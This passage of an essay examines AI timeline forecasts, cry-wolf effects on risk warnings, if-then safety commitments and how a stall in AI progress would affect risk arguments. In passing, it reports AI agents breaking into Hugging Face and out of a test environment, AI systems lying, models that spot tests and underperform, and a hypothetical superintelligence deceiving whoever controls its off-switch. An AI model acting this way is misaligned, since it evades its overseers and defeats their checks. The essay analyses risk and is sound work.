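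Russell found it hard to keep dates out of the discussion. When asked at a World Economic Forum meeting when superintelligent AI might arrive, he guessed that it would be within his children's lifetime and stressed that this was "strictly off the record". A newspaper published his guess less than two hours later, according to *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* (Dihal, 2020). In his 2019 book he called the arrival "inherently unpredictable" and gave a timeline of about eighty years, longer than most AI researchers did. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, took him to be asking only for a few people to look into the problem. That request is consistent with his long timeline, since a few researchers cost little enough to fund even if the machines are eighty years away.

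### The record of past forecasts

Dates would be more useful if people were good at choosing them. Armstrong and Sotala tested whether they are, using a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers at Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute had collected from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for machines with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year of 50 percent probability if the forecaster gave one.

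The forecasts often differed by fifty years, but many clustered in one range. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34 percent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The non-expert forecasts were similar, with 13 out of 33 in that range, and 15 forecasts that had already failed also showed a similar pattern.

A popular explanation for the cluster is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but far enough away that nobody will check the forecast during the researcher's career. The paper calls its evidence for this weak. It also tested the idea that enthusiasts predict that AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts for which it could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of the expected death, which counts against the idea.

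The comparison with failed forecasts is less damaging than it looks. A forecast made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it predicted a date within 42 years, so the failed group was bound to contain mostly short-range forecasts.

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had used described how a forecaster reached the prediction, and one of its possible entries was "expert authority". Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil were all on both sides of the supposed divide, because they had sometimes given reasons and sometimes relied on their standing. Both men agreed that this was an error. Armstrong then recounted the forecasts by profession, and his figures appear in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong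 AI will arrive?*

| Forecasters | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small but clearly differ. People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest. They may have known more about it, or expecting it soon may have led them to work on it. In the recount, people still tended to say AGI was 10 to 25 years away, especially those who talk about it most.

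Muehlhauser found that early AI hype was real but that later writers often exaggerated it. He also doubted that anyone should draw strong conclusions from a collection of forecasts like his. About 70 percent of the individual forecasts he examined came from three groups: the first AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI papers contained no forecast of how fast the field would advance, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was one who did. In 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two without a real breakthrough in understanding the brain.

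Surveys reach people who would never volunteer a forecast. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median respondent to Donald Michie's 1972 poll expected human-level AI in fifty years, while the median in almost every later survey was thirty to forty. Those fifty years ended in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was not human-level AI, but the typical specialist of 1972 missed by much less than Herbert Simon did.

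The record of AI forecasts is a much better reason to distrust precise dates than to assume that today's forecasts are too early. It doesn't show that AI researchers always say "twenty years". People rarely improve without feedback, and AI forecasters get almost none, because the machine either exists or doesn't. They are also guessing about two kinds of work. Managers can often estimate how long a big engineering project will take, because it mostly needs effort and money, but mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will solve a famous problem, because that takes a new idea. Forecasts based on the growth of computing power treat AI as an engineering project, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that forecasters often fail to show that no new ideas are needed.

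A later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), studied five well-known cases and found that experts were generally overconfident. Overconfidence is a fault whether the prediction is that advanced AI is near or far off. People who said in 2015 that nobody need worry for generations were also making a timing claim, and they had no better record to support it.

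### Waiting for an alarm

Some critics accept the conditional claim but want to wait for a clear sign that the machines are near. Yudkowsky argued against waiting in his 2017 essay.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley gave students a questionnaire and let smoke into the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students reacted 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thinks the students feared looking foolish more than they feared fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

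Yudkowsky argued that no event will serve as a clear alarm for AI, because people will be able to explain away every sign. Most people also cannot tell how close an invention is. Even inventors have misjudged it, so people outside the leading project had little chance. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one.

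Yudkowsky asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other suggested a score of 80 or 90 percent on puzzles like Terry Winograd's sentences about the councilmen and the demonstrators, on which programs were then getting 50 or 60 percent. A few months later, a paper reported about 70 percent. This did not prove the second forecaster wrong, but the gap had halved in much less than half the time.

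Wright and Fermi are selective examples, because Simon and Newell, also leading inventors in their field, expected a computer chess champion thirty years too early. But this shows only that inventors can be wrong in both directions, which doesn't justify waiting for a sign that AGI is close. Events since 2017 mostly support Yudkowsky. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists achievements once proposed as the signal, including winning at Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. AI has done all of them, but none led to wide agreement that AGI was close.

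He was less right about what would move people. He expected any general panic to come from something like a Hollywood film, but in 2023 it came from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the public statements of leading scientists, which were fairly sensible reasons. For some months ministers and company heads could talk about extinction without embarrassment. These events had the social effect of an alarm, but they did not produce agreement on how much time was left or what to do.

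The essay ends with a choice: "You can either act despite that, or not act." MIRI, as Yudkowsky's institute was later named, reprinted the line in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The choice leaves open how much to do, and dates matter again in deciding that.

### What a warning loses without a date

Governments and charities have to decide what to fund first. A small research programme on controlling AI is cheap enough to start whether dangerous AI is ten years away or sixty. Halting AI development early would forgo whatever safer progress would have brought before dangerous AI arrived, such as new medicines, and the loss would be much greater if that took forty years rather than three. The date therefore matters more when people ask for more. Russell could talk about eighty years because he was asking for a few researchers, but Dario Amodei, who in September 2026 asked the whole industry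 to slow down, had to say what might happen within 6 to 12 months. Etzioni was too quick in 2016 to treat a distant date as if it removed the danger, but he was right that it affects how much people should do now.

A warning without a date is hard to prove wrong. If someone warns that disaster will come when machines are capable enough, and no disaster comes, they can say the machines are not capable enough yet. Vernor Vinge gave dates in 1993 to avoid this problem.

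The usual reply is that the conditional claim makes predictions of its own. If Steve Omohundro was right that capable machines will resist being switched off, signs of this should appear as machines improve. That reply is fair, but it leads to the third objection, that much of the best evidence about danger now comes from current systems. Daniel Kokotajlo relied on such evidence when he said, in an interview that Prospect quotes, "We're catching our AIs lying." Amodei relied on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who warned about AI risk but refused to discuss what AI can do would have to leave out this evidence and return to thought experiments about chess robots and paperclips.

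A risk warning can avoid forecasts and still use evidence of what AI systems have already done. Nobody can yet check the claim that "AI will run a laboratory by 2028", whereas investigators can look at the logs to check the claim that "this model broke out of its test environment in July". A warning based on the July incident still depends on a capability claim and can be hype if that claim is inflated, but outsiders can find this out without waiting years.

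Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take roughly this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, though they criticize most extinction warnings. They sort opinions by whether a person takes seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether that person takes seriously the obstacles that slow it down, such as regulation and habit. They take both seriously themselves. They think that AI executives and many of the industry's fiercest critics make the same mistake, since both expect superintelligence to sweep the obstacles aside. Other people rely on the obstacles and want to keep everything as it is.

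Their main remedy is resilience, a society's ability to absorb attacks and accidents, because they expect very capable models to stay widely available. Good hospital defences are useful whether a dangerous model arrives in 2027 or 2040, so this advice doesn't depend on when that happens. They still track capabilities, and plan to test repeatedly whether AI can do open-ended research, which would be an early warning that it might soon improve itself. In their first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Most other tests use tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved very fast, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones.

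In 2017 Yudkowsky predicted that shortly before AGI arrived, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers. The rejected papers fit his prediction uncomfortably well. Unlike the sceptics he described, though, Kapoor and colleagues have said in advance which result would worry them, and they intend to keep looking for it. They announced a new research organisation in the same essay, so they have a stake in this kind of testing, though the results could easily embarrass them.

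Their position also includes a claim about timing. Resilience takes years to build, and they can recommend it as the central defence because they expect people and organisations to determine the pace of change. If a laboratory's AI began improving itself within a year, most hospitals would not be ready.

### What a missed date costs

Some invented numbers show how much a missed date should matter to a reasonable listener. The figures are purely illustrative.

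A listener thinks that a warner is probably careful (0.6) but may be an alarmist (0.4). The warner predicts some event by a certain year. If the warner is an alarmist, such events fail to happen 95 percent of the time. If the warner is careful, they happen as often as the warner says. After a miss, the listener's trust should be

P(careful, after a miss) = 0.6 × m / (0.6 × m + 0.4 × 0.95)

where m is the chance of a miss if the warner is careful. If the warner gave the event a 20 percent chance, m is 0.8, and trust slips from 0.60 to 0.48/0.86, or about 0.56. If the warner gave it 90 percent, m is 0.1, and trust collapses to 0.06/0.44, or about 0.14.

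The listener cannot judge the conditional claim directly, so belief in it rests on the warner's character. Say it is 0.30 if the warner is careful and 0.05 if the warner is an alarmist. At the start that makes

0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20

The same sum with the new levels of trust gives the belief after a miss or a hit.

| The warner's forecast | Trust after a miss | Belief after a miss | Belief after a hit |
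|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| 90 percent | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.29 |

Belief in the conditional claim can therefore fall by more than half after a failed prediction that has no direct bearing on it. This is the cry-wolf effect, and it can be a reasonable reaction for a listener who has to rely on the warner.

A warner who exaggerates can expect to be believed less. Suppose the true chance of an event is 20 percent, but the warner says 90 percent to get attention. One time in five, the event happens and the audience's belief rises to 0.29. The other four times, it doesn't happen and belief drops to 0.08. The average is about 0.13, whereas an honest forecast would have left belief at about 0.20. Exaggerating may still help the warner if it draws attention now and the forecast isn't proved wrong until after the vote.

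A listener who checks the argument directly need not update this way. Suppose she reads it, follows each step and gives the conclusion a probability of 0.20 on its merits. She would give the same figure if she learned that an alarmist wrote it. When her trust falls to 0.14, the sum is

0.14 × 0.20 + 0.86 × 0.20 = 0.20

and the miss changes nothing. Armstrong and Sotala suggest a way to practise this with claims from people who are not experts. Ask whether the prediction would seem more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If the answer changes, the reader is still judging the author.

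Few people can check every step of a risk argument themselves. Omohundro's argument about goals is only a few pages long, and a patient reader can look for gaps in it. But nobody outside OpenAI can fully check what its agents did in July 2026, so that part of the case still depends on trust. A missed forecast also counts against the risk argument if the forecast and the argument rest on the same theory of AI progress.

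### Giving a range

The most obvious compromise is to keep the forecast and state its uncertainty, as Ord argues in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for Forethought. His main example is Kokotajlo's forecast at that time for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. The forecast peaked in 2028 and had its midpoint in 2030, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27 percent chance that such AI would arrive by 2028, and his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Summarizing this forecast as "four years" would report the midpoint accurately but mislead almost everyone.

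Academics who name a year may mean the midpoint of a range, but Ord writes that most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that the event has not happened. He expected *AI 2027* to draw such complaints. In the comments on *Broad Timelines*, one of the scenario's co-authors explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's midpoint when they began writing. By the time he moved it to 2028, the draft was nearly finished and changing the year would have been a lot of work. One reader replied that a later year would have kept the story relevant for longer. Another thought a leader in the field should warn people about an early date even if it is less than 50 percent likely. Both views are reasonable, but the second calls for a title that doesn't look like a prediction.

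Date ranges are hard to use in conversation. One commenter had been telling friends "between 2030 and 2040" and thought it sounded "pathetically vague". Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

Very wide ranges bring back the problem of warnings that can't be proved wrong. Another commenter noted that Kokotajlo's 80 percent range for superintelligence was then 168 years wide, from 2027 to 2195, so no one reading the forecast now will live to see it miss at the far end. The remedy is to make many smaller forecasts alongside the big one. If a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20 percent chance of happening in the next two years, about ten should happen. If two or thirty do, the public has learned something about the forecaster. Yudkowsky asked the panel for this kind of forecast.

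### If-then commitments

A second compromise ties precautions to a measurement instead of a date. In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to take a stated precaution before going further if tests show that an AI can do something dangerous. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon until it has protected the model against theft and misuse. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set such thresholds.

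People who disagree about when AI will develop a dangerous ability can still commit now to taking a precaution if it does. A sceptic who thinks the ability is fifty years away can sign because they expect the commitment to require nothing of them until then. Someone who expects the ability next year can sign because they expect the precaution to take effect that year. Etzioni's "canaries" were an early but incomplete version of this idea, because he named the signs that should cause worry but not what anyone would do if they appeared.

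An if-then commitment is also an attempt to build the alarm that Yudkowsky thought impossible, though a more limited version of it. People have never agreed on which achievement would mean that AGI is near, but they don't have to if the alarm is for a particular ability and the harm it could do. They also agree on the response beforehand, when nobody is yet under pressure to ignore the alarm.

Warnings about AI have to come early enough for people to act on them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* discusses the claim that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop a dangerous AI. Steven Pinker gave the simplest version when he wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". According to the paper, checkpoints before superintelligence are worth having, but later ones, such as pulling the plug, are doubtful because a machine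 that outthinks people could persuade or deceive whoever is at the switch.

How early is early enough depends on speed. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at level D, doubles every d months, and the safeguards take t months to prepare. The threshold then has to be no higher than

D / 2^(t/d)

If preparation takes a year and the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, METR's long-run figure, the threshold for starting preparation must be about a third of the dangerous level. If the length doubles every four months, the threshold must be an eighth of that level. A commitment therefore doesn't need a date, but whoever sets the threshold still has to estimate how fast AI is improving. If they underestimate the pace, preparation will finish after AI has reached the dangerous level.

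The tests may mislead as well. A model that detects a test can perform below its ability, and tests with easily checked answers may show abilities that fail in messier work or miss abilities that appear only in such work. The last weakness is that a company can rewrite its own promise, and it will be most tempted to when the threshold is near and a rival is ahead. A law would be harder to rewrite, but legislators would have to be convinced that the threshold justifies one, and they usually ask when anyone expects to reach it.

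### Planning for many dates

Ord proposes planning for all the plausible dates instead of arguing about which is right. His midpoint for transformative AI (roughly, AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong) was 2038, and his 80 percent range ran from 3 to 100 years. He warns that a minister might misuse such a range by picking the most convenient date, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and assumes it won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably not happen until it is too late to do much.

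The chance that transformative AI will arrive soon reduces the value of an individual's long projects less than people expect. Forethought uses the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. Ord thought there was about a one in five chance that transformative AI would arrive within that time, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its value. It is therefore worth starting if it would otherwise be only somewhat better than the quicker alternatives. The same applies to training students or founding a field of research. The discount would be much larger with AI Futures' November 2026 forecasts, so Ord's method shows which decisions the disagreement about dates affects but doesn't resolve it.

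The best objection came from a commenter on *Broad Timelines* who accepted the wide range of possible arrival dates but still thought most people should focus their work on the early ones. The commenter argued that if AI arrives soon, fewer people will have prepared and the danger will be greater, and that planning is easier for a world that resembles the present one. Work aimed at an early arrival is also often useful if AI arrives later, while a ten-year project is worth little if AI arrives in three years. The commenter put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five.

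This is a sound way to divide a fixed number of researchers, but a riskier guide to what they should say in public. A team can work on the 25 percent case without harming its reputation, as long as it tells people the figure is 25 percent. Ord thought people already working on AI risk might be close to betting on an early date, and he advised them to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI came late.

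## What a stall in progress would do to today's arguments

A stall is a marked slowdown in AI investment, technical progress or practical use, and any one of these can happen without the others. Investment can fall while the technology improves, as happened with internet companies in 2000. Models can stop improving while businesses still find new uses for them. Or models can keep improving while hospitals and banks work much as before. The GPT-5 episode of 2025 was milder than any of these, yet White House officials treated it as proof that the pessimists were wrong. A real stall would give those officials a stronger case, but how much stronger would depend on which of the three had slowed.

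### A crash, a plateau or slow adoption

In early December 2026, a market crash was the easiest of the three to imagine. The Nasdaq had fallen 10 percent in the week to 20 November, its worst week since March 2020. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares lost more than 8 percent on their second day of trading and closed near the offer price. NPR blamed higher interest rates (which make data centres more expensive to finance), turmoil in Nvidia's leadership, and the election victory of Democrats who had promised tougher rules for AI. Two weeks earlier, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), UBS analysts had estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028.

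None of those causes was a disappointing model, but a disappointing model did contribute when AI shares fell again on 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months after a muted response to GPT-6.2, at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20 percent below the company's target. The Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) described a deeper worry that AI may never produce enough profit and productivity to justify the spending on it.

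The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Nvidia, for example, invests in and lends to AI companies that buy its chips. According to the Bank's figures, reported in Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and their debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank warned that lower expectations of AI revenue could strain these commitments. In the same report, it noted that AI's abilities were still growing and that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to align and control AI agents. The Bank's officials were worried about both a crash and the control of AI, and these concerns are compatible.

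A technical plateau looked much less likely in the short run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is well below the sixfold growth of 2023, but it is still a doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a recorded discussion, one researcher said they would not be "that surprised" if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years. AI helped to prove it in November 2026.

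The limits come into view around 2030. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 study by Epoch, concluded that developers would probably be able to train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by then, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 took. Training runs were growing fourfold a year, and at that rate a 10,000-fold increase takes

log 10,000 / log 4 ≈ 6.6 years

To increase computing power much further, companies would need many more power stations and then more chip factories. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years to build, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. Companies therefore have to commit to each larger data centre earlier, with less evidence that the last one paid off.

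Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027* and a forecaster best known for early AGI dates, has made a similar argument about the cost of training. He put the largest training run of 2020 at $3 million to $5 million and thought the cost had risen by two and a half orders of magnitude, or about 316 times, in the five years since. Another such rise would mean a $500 billion training run in 2030, which he thought technology companies could not afford. If AI has not begun to automate the economy by the end of the decade, he expects "a bit of an AI winter" and thinks AGI could then take a long time.

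The evidence on adoption is mixed. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, another Epoch study, Owen (2025) expected AI's effects on society to lag well behind its abilities, by very different amounts in software and drug development. But in Epoch AI's discussion of 2040, a researcher said that AI was spreading "extraordinarily fast" and that the expected roadblocks did not seem to exist so far. Two flat months at OpenAI are only weak evidence of slower adoption, since its customers may have gone to a competitor.

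One kind of stall can also lead to another. If businesses adopt AI slowly, revenue disappoints, investors sell, and laboratories have less to spend on computing. But a crash would delay progress by less than people might expect, because the chips already in use would keep running. Suppose companies added an amount A of computing this year, after increasing their purchases 2.5-fold every year, and that nothing wears out. They now own

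A × (1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + …) = A / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67A

If a crash holds purchases at A a year for the next two years, the total still rises to 3.67A, which is 2.2 times its present level, compared with 6.25 times without the crash. If growth then resumes at the old rate, the industry reaches that 6.25-fold total about 20 months late. A crash that cut purchases instead of freezing them would cause a longer delay. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, arrived at a similar figure by judgement in *AI stocks could crash* (2024). He thought that a 50 percent fall in AI shares might move his forecast for transformative AI back by a couple of years.

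### Which arguments would suffer

People who warn about AI rely on several arguments, and each kind of stall would damage different ones.

| Argument | Market crash | Technical plateau | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of misaligned goals | Unaffected, since it does not involve money | Not refuted, but less urgent while the machines it describes stay out of reach | Unaffected |
| Observed misbehaviour in current models | Unaffected, since the records remain | Holds for today's models but matters less as a sign of worse to come | Holds, though fewer systems are in a position to do harm |
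| Misuse in cyberattacks and biology | Holds, and defenders may have less money | Holds for what models can already do; fears about later models weaken | Holds or grows, if attackers adopt AI before defenders do |
| Extrapolation of trends | Weakened, since the trends depend on spending | Loses most of its support | Technical trends hold; forecasts about the economy fail |
| AI automating AI research | Delayed if laboratories cut their computing | Badly weakened | Mostly unaffected, since a laboratory can use its own product |
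| Concentration of power | Could grow, if only the richest companies survive | Weakened, since rivals catch up | Delayed, since power comes from use |

A plateau cannot refute the theory of misaligned goals, because the theory is about machines more capable than the ones people would then have. The evidence against it would be a very capable machine that behaves well and is not pretending, and no one could build one during a plateau. Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" would be as sound as before, but also as hard to test as it was in 2008, and its supporters might again talk mostly to each other.

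A stall would not change the evidence of misbehaviour already observed, such as what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. But it would undermine Dario Amodei's extrapolation from that incident to agents that could soon take over the internet. A stall would also give engineers time to work on one generation of models. If they fixed the misbehaviour, sceptics could fairly say that it had been an ordinary engineering problem. If they still had not fixed it after several years, the warning would be stronger than it is now.

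Fears of misuse depend least on further progress. The Bank of England warned, according to Dow Jones, that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are cheap and that users can easily remove their safeguards. A crash would not delete the copies people have already downloaded. The evidence about cyberattacks is already strong, since Anthropic's model found flaws that programmers then had to repair. The public evidence about biological misuse is thinner, and a plateau would weaken that argument more.

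A plateau would most weaken the arguments from extrapolation and automated research, which also did the most to shorten forecasts in November 2026. If OpenAI's agents never completed a larger share of research tasks than they did in October, they might roughly double the speed of research, which would be useful but far from an explosion. People who believe in an explosion could reply that a laboratory might be just short of the point where improvements feed on themselves. That is possible, since Eliezer Yudkowsky's reactor example shows how similar the two sides of that point can look, but the same reply could explain away a plateau of any length.

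A crash could increase the danger that AI will concentrate power. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the dot-com crash removed the weaker internet companies and that Google and Microsoft later used the internet to dominate much of the economy. After an AI crash, a few large firms could buy failed competitors' data centres and hire their staff cheaply. A plateau, by contrast, would let smaller companies and other countries copy the leaders' methods.

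If these judgements are right, a market crash is the most likely kind of stall and should damage the arguments least. In practice, it might still damage them a good deal, because share prices are the only measure of AI that most people see every day.

### What studies of false alarms have found

Todd predicted that after a crash, people who had loudly urged caution could be "branded as alarmists" and would look foolish for a while, though he did not think this would be rational. Some people were making the charge even without a crash. At a *New York Times* event in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended. Few well-known warnings had said that those particular systems would end it. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, said in 2023 that machines smarter than people might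 arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast wrong before 2043.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornadoes, because American forecasters issue thousands of warnings and keep records of the results. About 75 percent of the warnings are false alarms. The false-alarm ratio is

false-alarm ratio = warnings with no tornado / all warnings

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared this ratio in different parts of the United States with tornado deaths and injuries there from 1986 to 2004. They used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12 to 29 percent more people and injure 14 to 32 percent more. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

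This result is striking because it is based on deaths, which are harder to misreport than survey answers. But the study has no data on what people did when they heard a warning, so the cry-wolf effect is an inference from the pattern of casualties. Places with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the regression did not account for.

Simmons and Sutter also found that forecasters could not easily save lives by warning less often. Longer notice of a tornado saved about as many lives as fewer false alarms did, and forecasters who wait for better evidence give shorter notice. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters later raised their threshold for issuing a warning while their skill stayed the same, so they gave fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing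 false alarms had merit despite the risks. People who warn about AI have the same choice. If they wait for overwhelming evidence, they will seldom be wrong, but their warnings may come too late to use.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports a laboratory study of the effect. Over a series of simulated nights, participants decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. Each night they received a temperature forecast and advice on whether to salt. People whose advice contained many false alarms followed it less often and made worse decisions than people whose advice contained few. A slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. But when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more and made better decisions.

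Later work casts doubt on how much the effect matters outside the laboratory. *Cry Wolf Effect?* used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and compared their answers about tornado warnings with their counties' records. Contrary to earlier studies, it suggested that concern about false alarms making people complacent may be exaggerated. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they would take shelter. What people say they would do is weaker evidence than casualties, but the surveys raise a problem for the cry-wolf explanation, because it is unclear how false alarms could make people less likely to take shelter if they don't know how often their local warnings are false.

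Little of this can be applied to AI quantitatively. Someone in Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year from the same office and learn within an hour whether each was right. Warnings about AI come from many people with different records, and most of these warnings have no date on which anyone can check them. Audiences also tend to lump the speakers together. To discredit warnings of extinction, the campaign group Pull the Plug listed Bill Gates's forecast about spam and Elon Musk's about Mars, as if they all came from the same source. Careful forecasters may therefore lose trust because of other people's mistakes, and stating probabilities would protect them only partly.

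The two cases also differ in what people have to give up. If p is the chance that the danger is real, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of the precaution, then acting is worthwhile when

p > C / L

A tornado warning that is wrong three times in four is still worth obeying if the trouble of sheltering is less than a quarter of the loss expected from being caught in a tornado without shelter. By the same test, a small research programme on controlling AI is worth funding even if the danger is unlikely. Halting the industry costs far more, so governments will want a higher probability of danger before they do it and will be angrier if the alarm was false. LeClerc and Joslyn's finding about probabilities probably carries over best to AI, because it concerns how people use uncertain advice. It also fits the earlier calculation that a forecaster who honestly gives a 20 percent chance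 loses very little trust when the event doesn't happen.

### The year-2000 bug

Sometimes a danger that people have prevented looks like a false alarm. To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so in 2000 many computers might have behaved as if it were 1900. In the late 1990s the press predicted failures in banks, power grids and missile systems. By then programmers had been working on the problem for years. A centre backed by the United Nations tracked how ready each country was, and Russia and the United States cooperated so that a faulty early-warning system would not start a nuclear war. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated the danger.

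The programmers argue that very little went wrong because they had fixed the software. This is partly right, but Italy and some other countries spent much less on repairs and also had few serious failures, so some of the money spent elsewhere was probably wasted. The comparison is imperfect, though, because countries that did little still received software that companies had already corrected.

AI differs from the year-2000 problem in three ways that put people trying to prevent a disaster in a worse position. The year-2000 problem had an undisputed date and a known fix, while researchers agree on neither for AI. People could also compare careful countries with careless ones after 2000, but if one careless AI laboratory can endanger everyone, there will be no unharmed careless laboratories to compare with careful ones. Comparison is still possible for smaller accidents. Companies could publish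 how often their AI agents tried to leave a test environment and what stopped them, so that outsiders could tell a prevented accident from an imaginary one.

This problem would be especially acute in an agreed slowdown. If the leading companies did as Amodei asked and held back their models, outsiders would see several years of modest improvements, just as they would in a plateau. Sceptics could then cite the slow progress as evidence that the slowdown had been unnecessary, even though the slowdown had caused it.

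### The fate of gray goo

Fears of self-replicating machines lost their standing even though nobody had prevented or tested anything. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described machines of molecular size that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If a machine makes a copy every 1,000 seconds, and each copy does the same, then after ten hours there are

2^(36,000 / 1,000) = 2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

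and soon afterwards they run out of raw material that people can spare. This was the "gray goo" that worried Bill Joy in 2000.

Over the next few years the warning lost nearly all its support among scientists. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that such machines were impossible because the "fingers" needed to handle single atoms would be too fat and too sticky. He also accused Drexler of frightening children. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone could build the machines in the foreseeable future, and focused instead on tiny particles that might be harmful to breathe. The same year Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular factories would not need machines that could live and copy themselves in the wild, so an accident was unlikely, though somebody might still build such machines on purpose.

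Governments were by then paying large sums for "nanotechnology", mostly for new materials and smaller electronic parts. Researchers who wanted that money had good reason to avoid association with a story about the end of the world. Smalley may also have been right. The conditional claim was never tested, and most people stopped asking about it because the technology developed under that name was so different.

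A long plateau could affect warnings about AI in a similar way. "AI" would come to mean reliable office software, and the people selling it would find talk of takeover embarrassing. But AI warnings would be harder to dismiss, for two reasons. AI researchers have working systems and records of what those systems did under weak oversight, while Drexler had drawings and calculations. And although Smalley spoke for most chemists, several of the most respected people in AI, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, are giving the warnings themselves.

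### Donors, laws and lost urgency

A crash would also reach people who work on AI risk through their budgets. Todd pointed out that much of the wealth of their donors depends on AI shares. As far as he could tell, Good Ventures, the foundation of a Facebook co-founder and his wife, still held shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. A fall in AI shares would probably coincide with a fall in other risky investments. Suppose a donor has 70 percent of a fortune in AI companies, which lose 60 percent of their value, and the rest in other assets, which lose 25 percent. The loss is

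0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 25% ≈ 50%

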